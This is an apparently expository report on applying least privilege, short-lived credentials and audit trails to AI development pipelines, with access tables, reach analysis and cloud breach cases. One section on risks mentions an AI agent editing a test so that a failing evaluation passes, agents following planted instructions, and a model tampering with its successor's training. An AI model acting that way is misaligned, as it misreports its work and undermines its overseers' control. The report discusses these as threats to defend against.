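# Least privilege, short-lived credentials and audit trails in AI development pipelines

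## The AI development pipeline and the three controls

An AI development pipeline is the chain of steps that turns raw data into a released model, together with the systems that run those steps. Engineers, outside labellers, scheduled programs and, increasingly, AI agents (AI models that act through tools, such as running code or calling services) all work on it. Each is an identity, meaning a person, program or agent that a computer system can recognise and grant permissions to. Each identity needs access to some part of the pipeline to do its work, but the same access lets it do damage, whether by accident, on purpose, or because someone else has taken over the account.

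Three controls that predate modern AI address this problem. Least privilege limits how much harm a break-in can do by giving each identity only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A credential is whatever proves an identity to a system, such as a password or key. Short-lived tokens are credentials that expire automatically after minutes or hours, which limits how long the harm can continue. An audit trail is a protected record of which identity did what, to which asset, when, and by whose authority. It stops very little by itself, but people can use it to find and trace a break-in.

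### From raw data to a released model

The companies behind the best-known models publish little about how they make them, so open projects give the clearest view. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) documents a language model with 16 billion weights from its first training run to its last. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) adds dates, hardware and licences for the early stages of a larger model, Soofi S.

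Development starts with data. The Instella team trained first on 7.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, mathematics and code from open collections. Soofi S used about 27 trillion, and its team also licensed an archive of German newspapers and trade press on terms that forbid passing it on. Cleaning programs then remove duplicates and junk. These programs need protection too. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that an attacker who knows how a filter works can write harmful text that gets past it, and an attacker who can alter the filter can make it less effective.

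In labelling, people or other models write example answers or mark which of two answers is better. Developers buy some of this work from outside firms, which brings their staff and systems into the pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labelled data gets less vetting than web text, because developers expect attackers on the open internet and tend to underestimate the threat from insiders.

The training job is a program that runs on a cluster of processors. It reads the data in batches, adjusts the weights after each batch, and follows settings that researchers choose beforehand, such as the mix of sources and the number of steps. A team from a dozen organisations trained Soofi S on up to 512 processors from 24 March to 13 May 2026, in a Munich facility that Deutsche Telekom operates. At intervals the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point, so that training can restart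 after a failure. Later stages also build on checkpoints. The Instella team merged several, each from a different data mixture, into a single model before continuing, so a change to one of those files would have affected every later stage.

Fine-tuning turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. Instella's developers trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns to give more of the kind that get a high score. Some developers get the score from a separate reward model. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, recommends storing reward models separately from the models they help to train and from the data.

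Evaluation runs alongside all of this and has more influence over which weights are kept than it seems to. The Soofi team trained for a further 11,920 steps at the end of one phase but discarded the resulting checkpoints because benchmark scores showed no clear gain. Anyone able to alter those scores could have changed which weights the team kept.

The surviving output goes into storage. In *Becoming the trainer*, Brett Hawkins, who attacks clients' systems at their request for IBM's X-Force Red team, describes two storage places. Artefact storage holds the output of every training run, and the model registry tracks the versions that may go into production. Release then copies a chosen version to customers or the public. The table shows how assets and identities are typically divided across the pipeline.

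| Stage | Main assets | Identities that touch them |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning data | Raw and cleaned text, filter code | Data engineers, collection and filtering programs |
| Labelling | Example answers, preference pairs | Outside labellers, labelling models |
| Training | Data mixture, training code, settings | Researchers, job scheduler, training job, cluster operator |
| Saving checkpoints | Unfinished weights, restart data | Training job, storage service |
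| Fine-tuning | Base weights, reward model, tuning data | Researchers, tuning jobs, AI agents |
| Evaluation | Test questions, scores | Evaluators, evaluation jobs, outside testers |
| Storing the model | Finished weights, version history | Registry service, release engineers |
| Release | Published files, signatures | Release program, the people who approve it |

Credentials and logs belong in every row. Hawkins found passwords in notebooks (interactive documents in which data scientists run code) and in the settings of training machines. According to *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for life scientists, logs, checkpoints and trained models may contain sensitive information, and the default permissions on a shared cluster are rarely sufficient.

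### Manipulation and leakage

Two kinds of harm matter in this pipeline. Manipulation is an unauthorised change to data, code, settings or weights. Leakage is the unauthorised release of any of these, or of the credentials that give access to them. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, distinguished these two violations from a third, which is blocking authorised people from using a system. Developers have their own reasons to prevent the third, since an outage immediately costs them money.

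Poisoning means changing training data so that the model learns something an attacker wants. For example, an attacker who can write to the dataset of paired better and worse answers might swap the two answers in a few hundred pairs on one subject. The next tuning run then teaches the model to prefer the worse answer on that subject, even though the reviewed training code is unchanged.

Data can leak without a break-in. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on its internal documents, including a salary file that only the personnel department may open. An employee outside that department asks the assistant about pay, and it answers with figures from the file. Access to the model has given the employee access to its training data. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a strict remedy, training a model for a group of users only on documents that every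 one of them may already read.

Leakage requires read access and manipulation requires write access, so it helps to grant the two separately. Hawkins's attacks on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, show how little access each requires. To copy a model, the attacker needed only read access to the registry and the file storage behind it. Replacing the model with a poisoned version required write access to the storage, but still only read access to the registry. Locking down the registry alone would have left the model files in storage unprotected.

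### Where the harm comes from

All seven of Hawkins's attack scenarios depend on a valid credential in the wrong hands. In one, an outsider gets into a company's network by phishing, takes a data scientist's login from a workstation, and finds a plain-text password for the model-tracking server in that person's notebook. That password is enough to download the models. Each system works correctly, accepting a valid credential and granting the access its owner could have had.

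An attacker can enter a pipeline through a compromised software dependency without logging in. Training code relies heavily on third-party packages; the Instella team, for instance, built its whole pipeline on open-source frameworks. If an attacker alters such a package before a developer installs it, the attacker's code runs with all the permissions of the job that loads it and can gather further credentials. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, describe the same danger in plug-ins, tokenizers and model files. Some model file formats can run code as soon as a program opens the file.

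Insiders are another threat, and they already have legitimate access. Banerjee and Aarne rate them a moderately likely source of attacks on a model's integrity, because legal penalties deter them but their knowledge of the systems makes it easier to succeed. They worry about senior executives, who can often override a security control and pass the request off as business need, and about junior researchers, who handle data, training code and weights every day and whose actions draw less attention.

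AI agents are the newest source of risk, and they can do harm that nobody intended. An agent told to make a failing evaluation pass might edit the test instead of fixing the fault. Another might follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file. Banerjee and Aarne also raise the possibility that a model with goals of its own could deliberately tamper with its successor's training. In each case, the damage depends on what the agent's account is allowed to do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) therefore asks developers to disclose whether their models can run commands or change code, with what privileges, and whether they can raise their own level of access.

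### How the three controls work

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that identity may do. Authentication doesn't stop a thief with a working password, or an insider or misdirected agent that already has legitimate access. Only authorisation can limit what they do, so least privilege, which works entirely through authorisation, matters most in these cases.

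The classic statement of least privilege is in the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than to stop attackers. They also noted that when fewer programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine after it is misused.

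Another principle in the same tutorial is to deny access by default, so that somebody has to justify each permission. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the person who needs it will complain the same day, whereas a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed because everything keeps working.

Working out what an identity can do is harder than reading a list of its permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with a user called O'Hara and a file X. One must check whether O'Hara may open the file, whether O'Hara may change the list of people who can open it, whether O'Hara may change who controls that list, and so on up. A credential's reach is everything an attacker could read or change by stealing it, including what it opens indirectly. In Hawkins's notebook case, the reach of the data scientist's login included a model server on a different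 platform.

The 1975 tutorial also mentions passwords that expire after a set date or number of uses, which limits how long a stolen one is useful. It notes that people cannot memorise random passwords that change often, so they write them down where others can find them. This is mostly not a problem for programs, which can request a new token every hour and discard the old one. If someone copies a one-hour token from a notebook, it stops working within the hour, whereas a permanent key would work until somebody noticed the theft and cancelled it, perhaps a year later.

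A token that expires after an hour can still give an intruder enough time to copy a model's weights. Soofi S has 31.6 billion weights, which fill about 63 gigabytes at two bytes each and take under nine minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Expiry is a good defence against an intruder who wants to stay and explore, but it does little to stop one who already knows which file to take. Denying the token access to that file is a better defence against the second kind of intruder.

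Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a precursor of the audit trail, which they called "compromise recording". For example, a system might record when someone last used each file and report this to the owner, who could then spot a use that made no sense. They had reservations about the approach because a clever intruder could undo the traces, including any record stored inside the system. This is why the definition of an audit trail includes the word "protected", meaning that the identities whose actions it records must not be able to edit it. The trail also depends on each account belonging to only one person or program. If six researchers share a login, the trail can show that the login was used to delete a dataset at 3 a.m., but not which researcher used it.

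### What differs from ordinary software

Much of this would apply equally to a company that makes accounting software, and Booth and colleagues wrote their guidance, which is still current, as a supplement to NIST's general framework for secure software. In October 2026, NIST was preparing more detailed controls for AI developers, the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which draw on that guidance. (A September 2026 executive order has US agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) But AI development makes each of the three controls harder to apply in ways that ordinary software development doesn't.

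Least privilege is hard to apply in AI development because the datasets are large and many people share them. An accounting program can do its job with access to a few tables, but a training job has to read trillions of tokens, so even the minimum permissions it needs expose an enormous amount of data. Researchers also often cannot say in advance what they will need. Booth and colleagues call AI development "more of an art than an exact science", with repeated rounds of adjustment to code, data and settings. A researcher investigating an odd result may want last month's checkpoint, a raw data source and another team's logs in one afternoon. If each request takes two days, managers will be tempted to grant everything at the outset. Banerjee and Aarne write that many security measures slow people down, which keeps companies from adopting them.

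Short-lived tokens are awkward for long jobs. The Soofi S run lasted 50 days, or 1,200 hours, so it would have needed about 1,200 one-hour tokens in succession. Some service has to keep issuing them, and its permission to do so is standing access, meaning that it is always on. Withdrawing access midway is also difficult. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that letting a user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may be severely disruptive. Cutting off a run that is using hundreds of processors is expensive.

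The finished model is the hardest part of the pipeline to secure. It is a file, and anyone with read access can copy it whole. Reviewers also can't inspect it for hidden changes as they can source code. Banerjee and Aarne stress that poisoned data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious traces. A developer can detect a later swap of a finished model by computing its hash, a short code that changes if the file does. This doesn't help much during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step and there is no fixed reference to compare them with. Developers could save every version, but the main training phase of Soofi S alone took 794,728 steps, and at 63 gigabytes each the copies would fill about 50 petabytes.

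That makes the records of how people and programs made the model very important, but they have gaps as well. Booth and colleagues concede that nobody can yet track every aspect of collection, processing and training. They advise developers to apply secure practices wherever they fit and to record which parts of a model those practices do not cover.

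## Deciding what each person and program may do

To apply least privilege, an organisation decides which assets each identity in its pipeline needs. It lists the assets, then the identities, and fills in a table of who needs what. It then turns the table into rules, refuses whatever the rules do not allow, and later removes permissions that the logs show are unused.

A first list of assets is usually too coarse. "Training data" counts as one asset only if everyone who needs part of it needs all of it. The Soofi S training data, a mixture of web text and licensed newspapers, would be at least two assets, because far fewer people need the newspapers. Settings files, evaluation scores and the storage behind the model registry also belong on the list, as do copies, because a checkpoint in a personal folder is worth as much to a thief as the original. RAND, an American research institute, recommends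 a central inventory of production models as a basis for controlling access to them.

Programs are harder to list than people, whose names the personnel department already has. Most programs run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and get their permissions from a role, a named set of permissions that many identities can share. Accounts and roles tend to outlive the projects that needed them. According to *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), an analysis of cloud data by the security company Tenable, 73% of the roles for Amazon's SageMaker were inactive. Idle roles don't get deleted because they cause no trouble, but an intruder who takes one over can still use its permissions.

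### A worked access table

Suppose six identities on a small team share one role that lets them read and write five assets. That makes 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 permissions, and a thief who steals any one credential gets ten of them. The team now lists what each identity does in its normal work, using R for reading and W for writing.

| Identity | Raw data | Training set | Training code and settings | Model store | Test scores | Total |
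|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection program | W | | | | | 1 |
| Cleaning program | R | W | | | | 2 |
| Researcher | | | R, W | | R | 3 |
| Training job | | R | R | W | | 3 |
| Evaluation job | | | | R | W | 2 |
| Release program | | | | R | | 1 |

Twelve permissions remain, an average of two per person or program, and each can still do its work. (The example leaves out the training job's own storage, where half-finished checkpoints stay.) Someone who steals a credential now directly gains one to three permissions, depending on whose it is.

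Permission to write often includes permission to add, overwrite and delete. The training job has to add a finished model to the store, but it never has to delete an old one. Cloud services allow much finer distinctions than read and write. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) point out in *Permissions on the Loose* that Amazon's storage service has more than a hundred separate actions. Few teams will want to go through all of them, but separating "add" from "overwrite and delete" takes little work and protects every earlier version of a dataset or model.

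Under deny by default, an empty cell means access is refused. The team writes only the twelve grants and no prohibitions, and a new dataset is closed to everyone until someone requests access and the team grants it.

### Roles and attributes

Entering permissions one by one works for six identities, but a company with 300 identities and 500 datasets needs a shorter way to write the table. Two methods are common.

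Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns identities to those roles. Everyone in the role "data engineer" gets that role's permissions, including new engineers when they join it. Attribute-based access control checks each request against rules about the properties of the identity, the asset and the circumstances. A rule might let a person read a dataset if it belongs to a project the person currently works on, its sensitivity is no higher than the person's clearance, and the request comes from the company's network.

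The number of roles multiplies when access depends on several things at once. With 12 projects, 3 levels of sensitivity and 4 kinds of work, a company may need up to 144 roles to cover every combination, while one attribute rule can cover them all. People also keep roles they no longer need. A researcher who changes project gets a new role and keeps the old one for years unless someone remembers to remove it. Under the attribute rule, an administrator updates one field and the old access stops.

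Under attribute rules, anyone who can edit the labels can change who gets in. Relabeling a dataset from "restricted" to "public", for example, gives the whole company access without any change to permissions. Attribute rules are also harder to check than roles, because an auditor who wants to know who can read a dataset has to evaluate the rules for every identity instead of looking up the members of a few roles. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) estimates that this takes about a billion operations for 1,000 users, compared with about 10,000 for the graph method it proposes. These figures are theoretical, and a computer can do a billion simple operations quickly, but it is harder for a person to predict the effect of a new rule.

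This suggests a mixture of roles and attributes for AI development. The programs that collect, train, evaluate and release do the same thing every day, so a fixed role for each is easy to write and audit. Researchers move between projects and datasets, so attributes suit them. *SecMLOps* (2026), a security framework for machine-learning pipelines, goes further and recommends adjusting permissions based on real-time analysis of user activity, along with regular reviews. That could help when a person who normally opens two datasets a day suddenly opens 200. It seems a poor fit for a training job, where a false alarm on day 40 could stop an expensive run.

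### Removing what the logs show is unused

The first version of the table will grant too much access, since people ask for what they might need. After some weeks the team can compare it with the logs. Amazon's Access Analyzer, for example, shows when someone last used a permission and can draft narrower permissions from a user's recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends running the tool periodically but warns that the draft may be too strict.

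A log covers only what happened while it ran. In the table above, the training job writes to the model store once, when it finishes. If a run lasts 50 days, like that of Soofi S, a 30-day log shows that permission as unused, and an administrator who trusts the log will remove it three weeks before the job needs it. The log should therefore cover the longest normal cycle of work, and somebody should review rare but important uses by hand, such as restoring from a backup.

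Another method is to work out from a program's code which permissions it needs. This finds rare uses that a log would miss, but it sometimes lists permissions the program doesn't need and misses ones it does. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) compared one such tool's predictions with what the steps of automated software builds did when they ran. The two matched in 33 of 46 cases. In ten, the tool listed a permission the step did not use, and in three it missed one the step needed. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested their own tool by redeploying applications with only the permissions it had identified as necessary. They found one genuine failure, in a function that called a cloud service through third-party code the tool couldn't follow.

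Mistakes of this kind are tolerable when a refusal does little harm. If a nightly cleaning program loses a permission it needs, it fails, the refusal appears in the log, and an engineer restores the permission in the morning. For long training runs, it is better to test the reduced permissions first on a short run that goes through every stage, including the final save.

### Reach: why the table misleads

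Anyone who can edit a job's code has the job's permissions. The researcher's row in the table has nothing under "Model store", but the researcher writes the code that the training job runs, and can add a line that copies the training set to another server or saves altered weights. The storage service accepts the request because that line runs under the training job's account.

Hawkins demonstrated this in one attack by using an access token stored on a shared drive to edit a project file in a company's code repository. An automated process, of a kind many teams set up, then fetched the new version and ran it on SageMaker, which gave him control of the training machine and any credentials stored there. In another attack he changed a notebook's settings instead of project code, attaching a start-up script that ran with full control of the machine the next time the notebook started.

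To find an identity's reach, one draws a graph. Each identity is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if A can act as B. There are four common ways for that to happen:

- A can edit code or settings that B runs.
- A can read a place where someone has stored B's credential.
- A can start a job and choose B as the account it runs under.
- A can write a file that executes code when B opens it.

The reach of A is then A's own permissions plus those of every identity found by following arrows from A. To find these identities, an analyst starts with A, adds the identities one arrow away, repeats the search from each of those, and stops when a round adds no new identities.

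In the example, one arrow runs from the researcher to the training job. It lets the researcher also read the training set and write to the model store, so the researcher's three permissions become five. Some model formats can run code when a file is opened. If the team uses one, there is also an arrow from the training job to the evaluation job, because the evaluation job opens files that the training job writes. If the release program opens them too, another arrow runs from the training job to the release program.

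| Identity | In the access table | Reach, if model files hold only numbers | Reach, if model files can run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleaning program | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Researcher | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Training job | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Evaluation job | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Release program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 18 |

With the unsafe format, someone who steals the researcher's credential gets seven of the ten permissions that the old shared role granted. The reduction from 60 to 12 was real, but it helped the most exposed person on the team much less than one would expect from the table.

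Chains can be longer, as in Hawkins's notebook case, where access passes in four steps from the data scientist's login to the notebook, the stored password, the tracking server and finally the model store. Every entry in an access table for the model store would be correct, but the table would list the tracking server and omit the data scientist.

Breaking any one of the four steps breaks this chain, but some breaks also stop other chains. If 30 notebooks contain the same password, there are 30 such chains, and removing the password from 29 notebooks leaves one chain intact. Revoking the tracking server's permission to read finished weights breaks all 30, including those that nobody has found.

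Automated tools can do this search, but simple ones stop too early. *SkyEye* (2025), which compares tools for mapping permissions in Amazon's cloud, gives the example of a user who can take on role B. Role B can modify a small program that runs under role C, which has administrator rights. A tool that checks the user's own permissions against a list of known dangerous ones can miss this, because the administrator rights are two steps away. *Scalable Privilege Analysis* describes a similar case, in which a user who may start virtual machines and choose their role gets the permissions of any available role.

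The count measures who can act as whom, so it misses poisoning, which doesn't require acting as anyone else. The collection program has a reach of one, but the raw data it writes goes into the training set and so affects the weights. A thief who steals an account with a low reach can't take over other accounts but may still be able to harm the model.

### Notebooks, clusters and other difficult places

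Some parts of a pipeline collect arrows because many people and jobs pass through them.

Code in a notebook runs under its machine's account, which often has broad permissions by default. Tenable (2025) found that 91% of organisations using SageMaker had at least one notebook with root access, meaning full control of the machine. Of the organisations using notebooks on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent, 77% had at least one running under a default service account with excessive permissions. An organisation with hundreds of notebooks is counted even if only one has such access, so these figures don't measure how many notebooks are exposed. Hawkins advises running notebooks as an ordinary user with minimal permissions and fetching passwords from a secret manager, which stores them encrypted, instead of typing them into cells.

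An experiment tracker records the settings and scores of each run so that researchers can compare them, and it often stores the resulting weights too. Everyone needs the run records, but very few people need the weights. It is therefore safer to handle the records and the weights in separate services, or at least to give each person their own login and keep finished models in storage that the tracker can write to but not read.

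Teams that share a cluster usually work in separate areas of the same machines. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a cluster, these areas are called namespaces. But the programs that manage the cluster have to work across namespaces. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) reports that Kubernetes operators, which carry out complex management tasks at users' request, usually hold substantial permissions across namespaces, and that someone can break the isolation between teams by sending a forged request to a badly written operator. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone with narrow permissions can make it use its wider permissions on their behalf.

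Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, found that the "Viewer" role on Google's Vertex AI, which is meant only for looking, allowed much more on clusters running Ray, a system for spreading AI work over many machines. A Viewer could open a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine, and from there get the credential of the cluster's service account, which could read and write the project's storage. When the researchers reported this, Google replied that the service was "working as intended". The researchers advise customers to check who has the Viewer role and to limit the underlying permissions to people who need to use the machines.

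Orchestration services start each stage when the previous one finishes. If one joined the worked example as a seventh identity and could run any code under the account of any of the five programs, it could use eight of the ten possible permissions, more than any other identity, even though its own row in the access table would be empty. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this worked on Vertex AI. Permission to create a training job was enough by itself to reach all the storage and database tables in a project, because every such job ran under a service account that could open them. Google has since fixed this. The general remedy is to let the orchestrator start only named jobs from approved code, each under its own account with only the permissions that job needs.

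Accounts that several stages share cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. If the cleaning program, training job and evaluation job used one account, each would have all seven of their permissions instead of two or three, and nobody could tell from the logs which one had acted. Platforms encourage sharing by supplying a default account. In 2026 Unit 42 found that the default account for AI agents on Vertex AI also had excessive permissions. Google recommended that customers replace it with their own account (The Hacker News, 2026).

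### Keeping the stages apart

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. For example, an identity that can both train models and write their test scores can record a pass for a model that failed. Separating permissions is meant to prevent any identity from controlling both a step and the check on it.

| Steps to separate | What one identity could do with both |
|---|---|
| Supplying data and changing the filters | Let its own bad data through |
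| Preparing training data and reading the secret test questions | Put the answers in the training set |
| Training a model and writing its scores | Pass a model that failed |
| Writing scores and releasing models | Publish an unsafe model with a good report |
| Using permissions and granting them | Give itself any of the above |

A simple way to arrange this is a one-way handover, in which each stage writes to a place that the next stage can only read. The worked example follows this pattern, with exactly one W in every column of the access table. Only the cleaning program can write the training set, so if the set turns out to be wrong, an investigator has one place to start.

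Reach can undo the separation without anyone noticing. In the table, nobody can write both models and scores, but if model files can run code, the researcher's seven permissions include both. One stolen credential is then enough to train a bad model and give it a good score. Two repairs bring the total back from 18 to 12. The team saves models in a format that holds only numbers, which removes the arrow from training to evaluation. It also requires a second person to approve changes to the release version of the training code, which removes the arrow from the researcher to the training job. Separation therefore has to hold in the graph as well as in the table, and the team should check it again whenever someone adds a tool.

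Larger organisations put the stages in different cloud accounts, so that a mistake in one stays there. This is the cloud version of RAND's advice to segment the systems that process weights. This separation depends on keeping ordinary work out of the account that manages the others. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which covers thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 96% of organisations on Amazon's cloud had the system for managing several accounts together, but 14% ran virtual machines in the management account itself, up from 9% a year before. A single compromised program in that account can lead to the loss of every account.

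### How much excess permission organisations have

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of excess permissions in AI developers' pipelines. The nearest evidence comes from cloud accounts and automated build systems, both of which AI developers use.

In the most detailed cloud study, Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined 789 open-source applications for Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on request. They worked out from the code which permissions each application needed and compared these with what the developers had granted. They found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The means were much further apart, at about 680 granted and 2.4 needed, because some applications used wildcards, symbols that stand for every action of a service. Those applications averaged 2,878 permissions, and the rest about 15.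 The researchers' analysis misses some calls, so it probably overstates the excess somewhat.

The study also shows how the excess arises. In 88.6% of the applications, one set of permissions covered every function, like the shared role in the worked example. In one task-list program, each of five functions needed only one database permission but had six, so the function meant only to list tasks could also delete them. Another application had 570 permissions, including 517 for deployment tools it didn't need while running.

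Security companies, which sell products to fix the problem, report higher figures. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) analysed more than 680,000 cloud identities and found excessive permissions in 99%. A figure that high suggests that even a trivial excess counted. Tenable counted only excess permissions that it rates as critical, and found them in 52% of program identities and 37% of human identities. It also found that Amazon's AI services could use roles with excessive permissions at 18% of organisations, which is the closest of these figures to this report's subject.

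Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) examined 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, and found that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. Much of that comes from people who never opened the application. Among those who did something, 83% of permissions went unused. Microsoft (2021) had already found such a gap in data from over 150 organisations, where more than 90% of cloud identities used under 5% of their permissions.

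Research on permissions in build systems usually focuses on GitHub Actions, which tests and publishes code automatically. Each job consists of steps, many written by outsiders, that all share the job's permissions. Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in popular projects and looked up what each step needs. In 46.3% of the jobs, at least one step had a permission that only another step needed. When they looked more closely at 42 of these jobs, they found that an average of six steps per job could write to the project, though only one needed to. In March 2025, an attacker took over a widely used step that lists changed files and made it print credentials into the build logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 projects.

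They also ran 39 of the jobs they had classed as having excess permissions, and 38 did have them at run time. The number fell to 14 when they ignored permission to read things that are already public. The lower number is fairer for open-source projects, but the higher one is more relevant to a company with private code, because a step that can read the company's repository can steal the code.

Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, checked whether developers limit what a workflow may do. In 71.2% of a sample of 382 workflows from 7,668 projects, developers set no limits and left the decision to the project's default setting. That default may be narrow, so the finding doesn't prove that these workflows had excessive permissions.

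In a 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 31% of the organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named excess permission as a cause. The figure relies on what the victims believe happened, but excess permission is a cause they could have removed in advance.

### The cost to researchers

Tighter permissions have only small drawbacks for machines. Moazen and colleagues built a system that limits each build step separately, and it made steps 7.9% slower on average. Of the 40 jobs that ran normally without the system, one failed under it because that job needed a kind of access to the machine that the system deliberately blocks.

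For people, there don't seem to be any published measurements of how much access controls slow AI research, but a rough estimate is possible. If 50 researchers each make two access requests a month and wait two working days for each answer, they wait a total of 200 working days a month. They can do other work in the meantime, but if even a quarter of that time is lost, the team loses 50 days a month. That is equivalent to two and a half full-time researchers, or 5% of the team. Losses like these lead teams to create shared roles.

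The solution is to make most requests unnecessary. AI companies publish little about how they handle exploration, but a common design in data-heavy work is an open sandbox, a separate area where researchers can do nearly anything with material that isn't sensitive. For language models, this could include small models, invented records and open text collections like those the Instella team used, but not the Soofi team's licensed newspapers. If the sandbox makes nine in ten requests unnecessary, the loss in the example falls to five days a month, or 0.5%.

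A sandbox only works if its accounts have no permissions elsewhere. Researchers will install untested packages in it, so the company should assume that an intruder is already inside. Code can leave the sandbox after review, but weights and datasets from it should not go into a release, since nobody can say what went into them. The protected pipeline runs the reviewed code again from the start, which takes extra computing time. This hardly matters for a small experiment, but for a large one the extra computing may outweigh the waiting that the sandbox saves, and the team may prefer to use the protected pipeline in the first place.

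Some questions can't be answered in the sandbox because they concern a checkpoint of the main model. For these, the best an organisation can do is respond quickly to the access request and grant access to only that file, expiring the same evening. An AI agent that helps with the work should have its own row in the access table instead of using the researcher's.

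## Issuing credentials that expire

Granting someone access to one checkpoint until the evening requires a credential that expires then. Many pipelines instead rely on stored keys, which a developer creates once, copies into code or a settings file, and seldom replaces. Rather than use a stored key, a job can request a short-lived token each time it runs, and people can get temporary access in a similar way.

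### How stored keys leak

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, searched for keys in 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three sites where developers share AI models. The apps are small web services that let visitors try a model. Hugging Face hosted 97% of them, and the data runs from September 2024 to December 2025. The researchers used a scanner called KeySentinel to search the text files in the apps' source code and container images (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). They found 3,418 different keys and tokens in 4,846 apps, or about one app in 200.

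The largest group was 662 private keys, which programs use to log in to servers or sign files. Some keys appeared in several apps because one developer had pasted the same key into all of them, or because developers had built their apps on a container image that already contained it. One official Replicate app contained a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate's team. The same token was in the container images of 76 other apps, so deleting it from the original would have left those copies in place.

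The count includes every key the scanner recognised, whether or not it still worked, so it measures how often developers leave keys in public rather than how much an attacker could have done with them.

Moving keys out of the code helps only partly. Hugging Face lets developers store them separately and passes them to the app when it runs, but the app may then print them in its log, which any user of the site could read. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 apps that seemed to expose keys this way. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94, which suggests about 176 of the 936 did so.

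In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub with a download link that contained a storage token for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The security company Wiz, which found the exposure, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token opened the entire storage account, not just the models. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Because the token allowed full control, anyone with the link could have replaced the models, whose file format can run code when a program opens it. Microsoft (2023) confirmed the exposure but concluded that it had put no customer data or other internal services at risk.

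The token was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day, someone extended it to October 2051, presumably because the download link had stopped working. Microsoft revoked the token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. By then it had been public for 1,069 days, 627 of them after the original expiry date. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link, but the company had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

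Microsoft recommends a lifetime of one hour or less for such tokens. That would have been too short for a public download page, where a link has to work for years. Wiz's advice to keep shared files in a separate storage account fits this case better, because a leaked token can then expose only files meant for outsiders.

### How a job gets a token without a stored key

Workload identity lets a job prove what it is without a password. The platform that started the job signs a statement about it, and a token service exchanges that statement for a token that allows one narrow action.

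Suppose a training job on a Kubernetes cluster needs to read the training set.

1. The cluster starts the job, and software on that machine asks the cluster's central server for an identity token. Under the design in Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens*, a machine may request tokens only for jobs running on it, so an intruder on one machine cannot collect the identities of jobs on the others.
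2. The central server signs the token with its private key, and the machine's software puts it in a file that the job can read.
3. The job sends this identity token to the token service and asks to read the training set.
4. The token service checks the signature and the claims, which are the individual statements in the token.
5. If a rule allows the request, the service returns an access token for reading the training set.
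6. The job presents the access token to the data store, which checks it and sends the data.

The identity token from step 2 might contain the following, in a simplified version of the format in Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*:

```
{
  "iss": "training-cluster",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:model-a:training-job",
  "aud": "token-service",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790003600,
  "kubernetes.io": { "pod": { "name": "train-run-07" } }
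}
```

The two long numbers are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 3,600 seconds apart, so the token lasts an hour. A pod is Kubernetes' unit for a running job. Anyone can read these claims, but changing them invalidates the signature.

| Claim | What the token service checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | The company trusts this cluster, and the signature fits the cluster's public key | Anyone could set up a cluster and sign tokens |
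| Subject (sub) | A rule gives this account what it is asking for | Any job on the cluster could read the training set |
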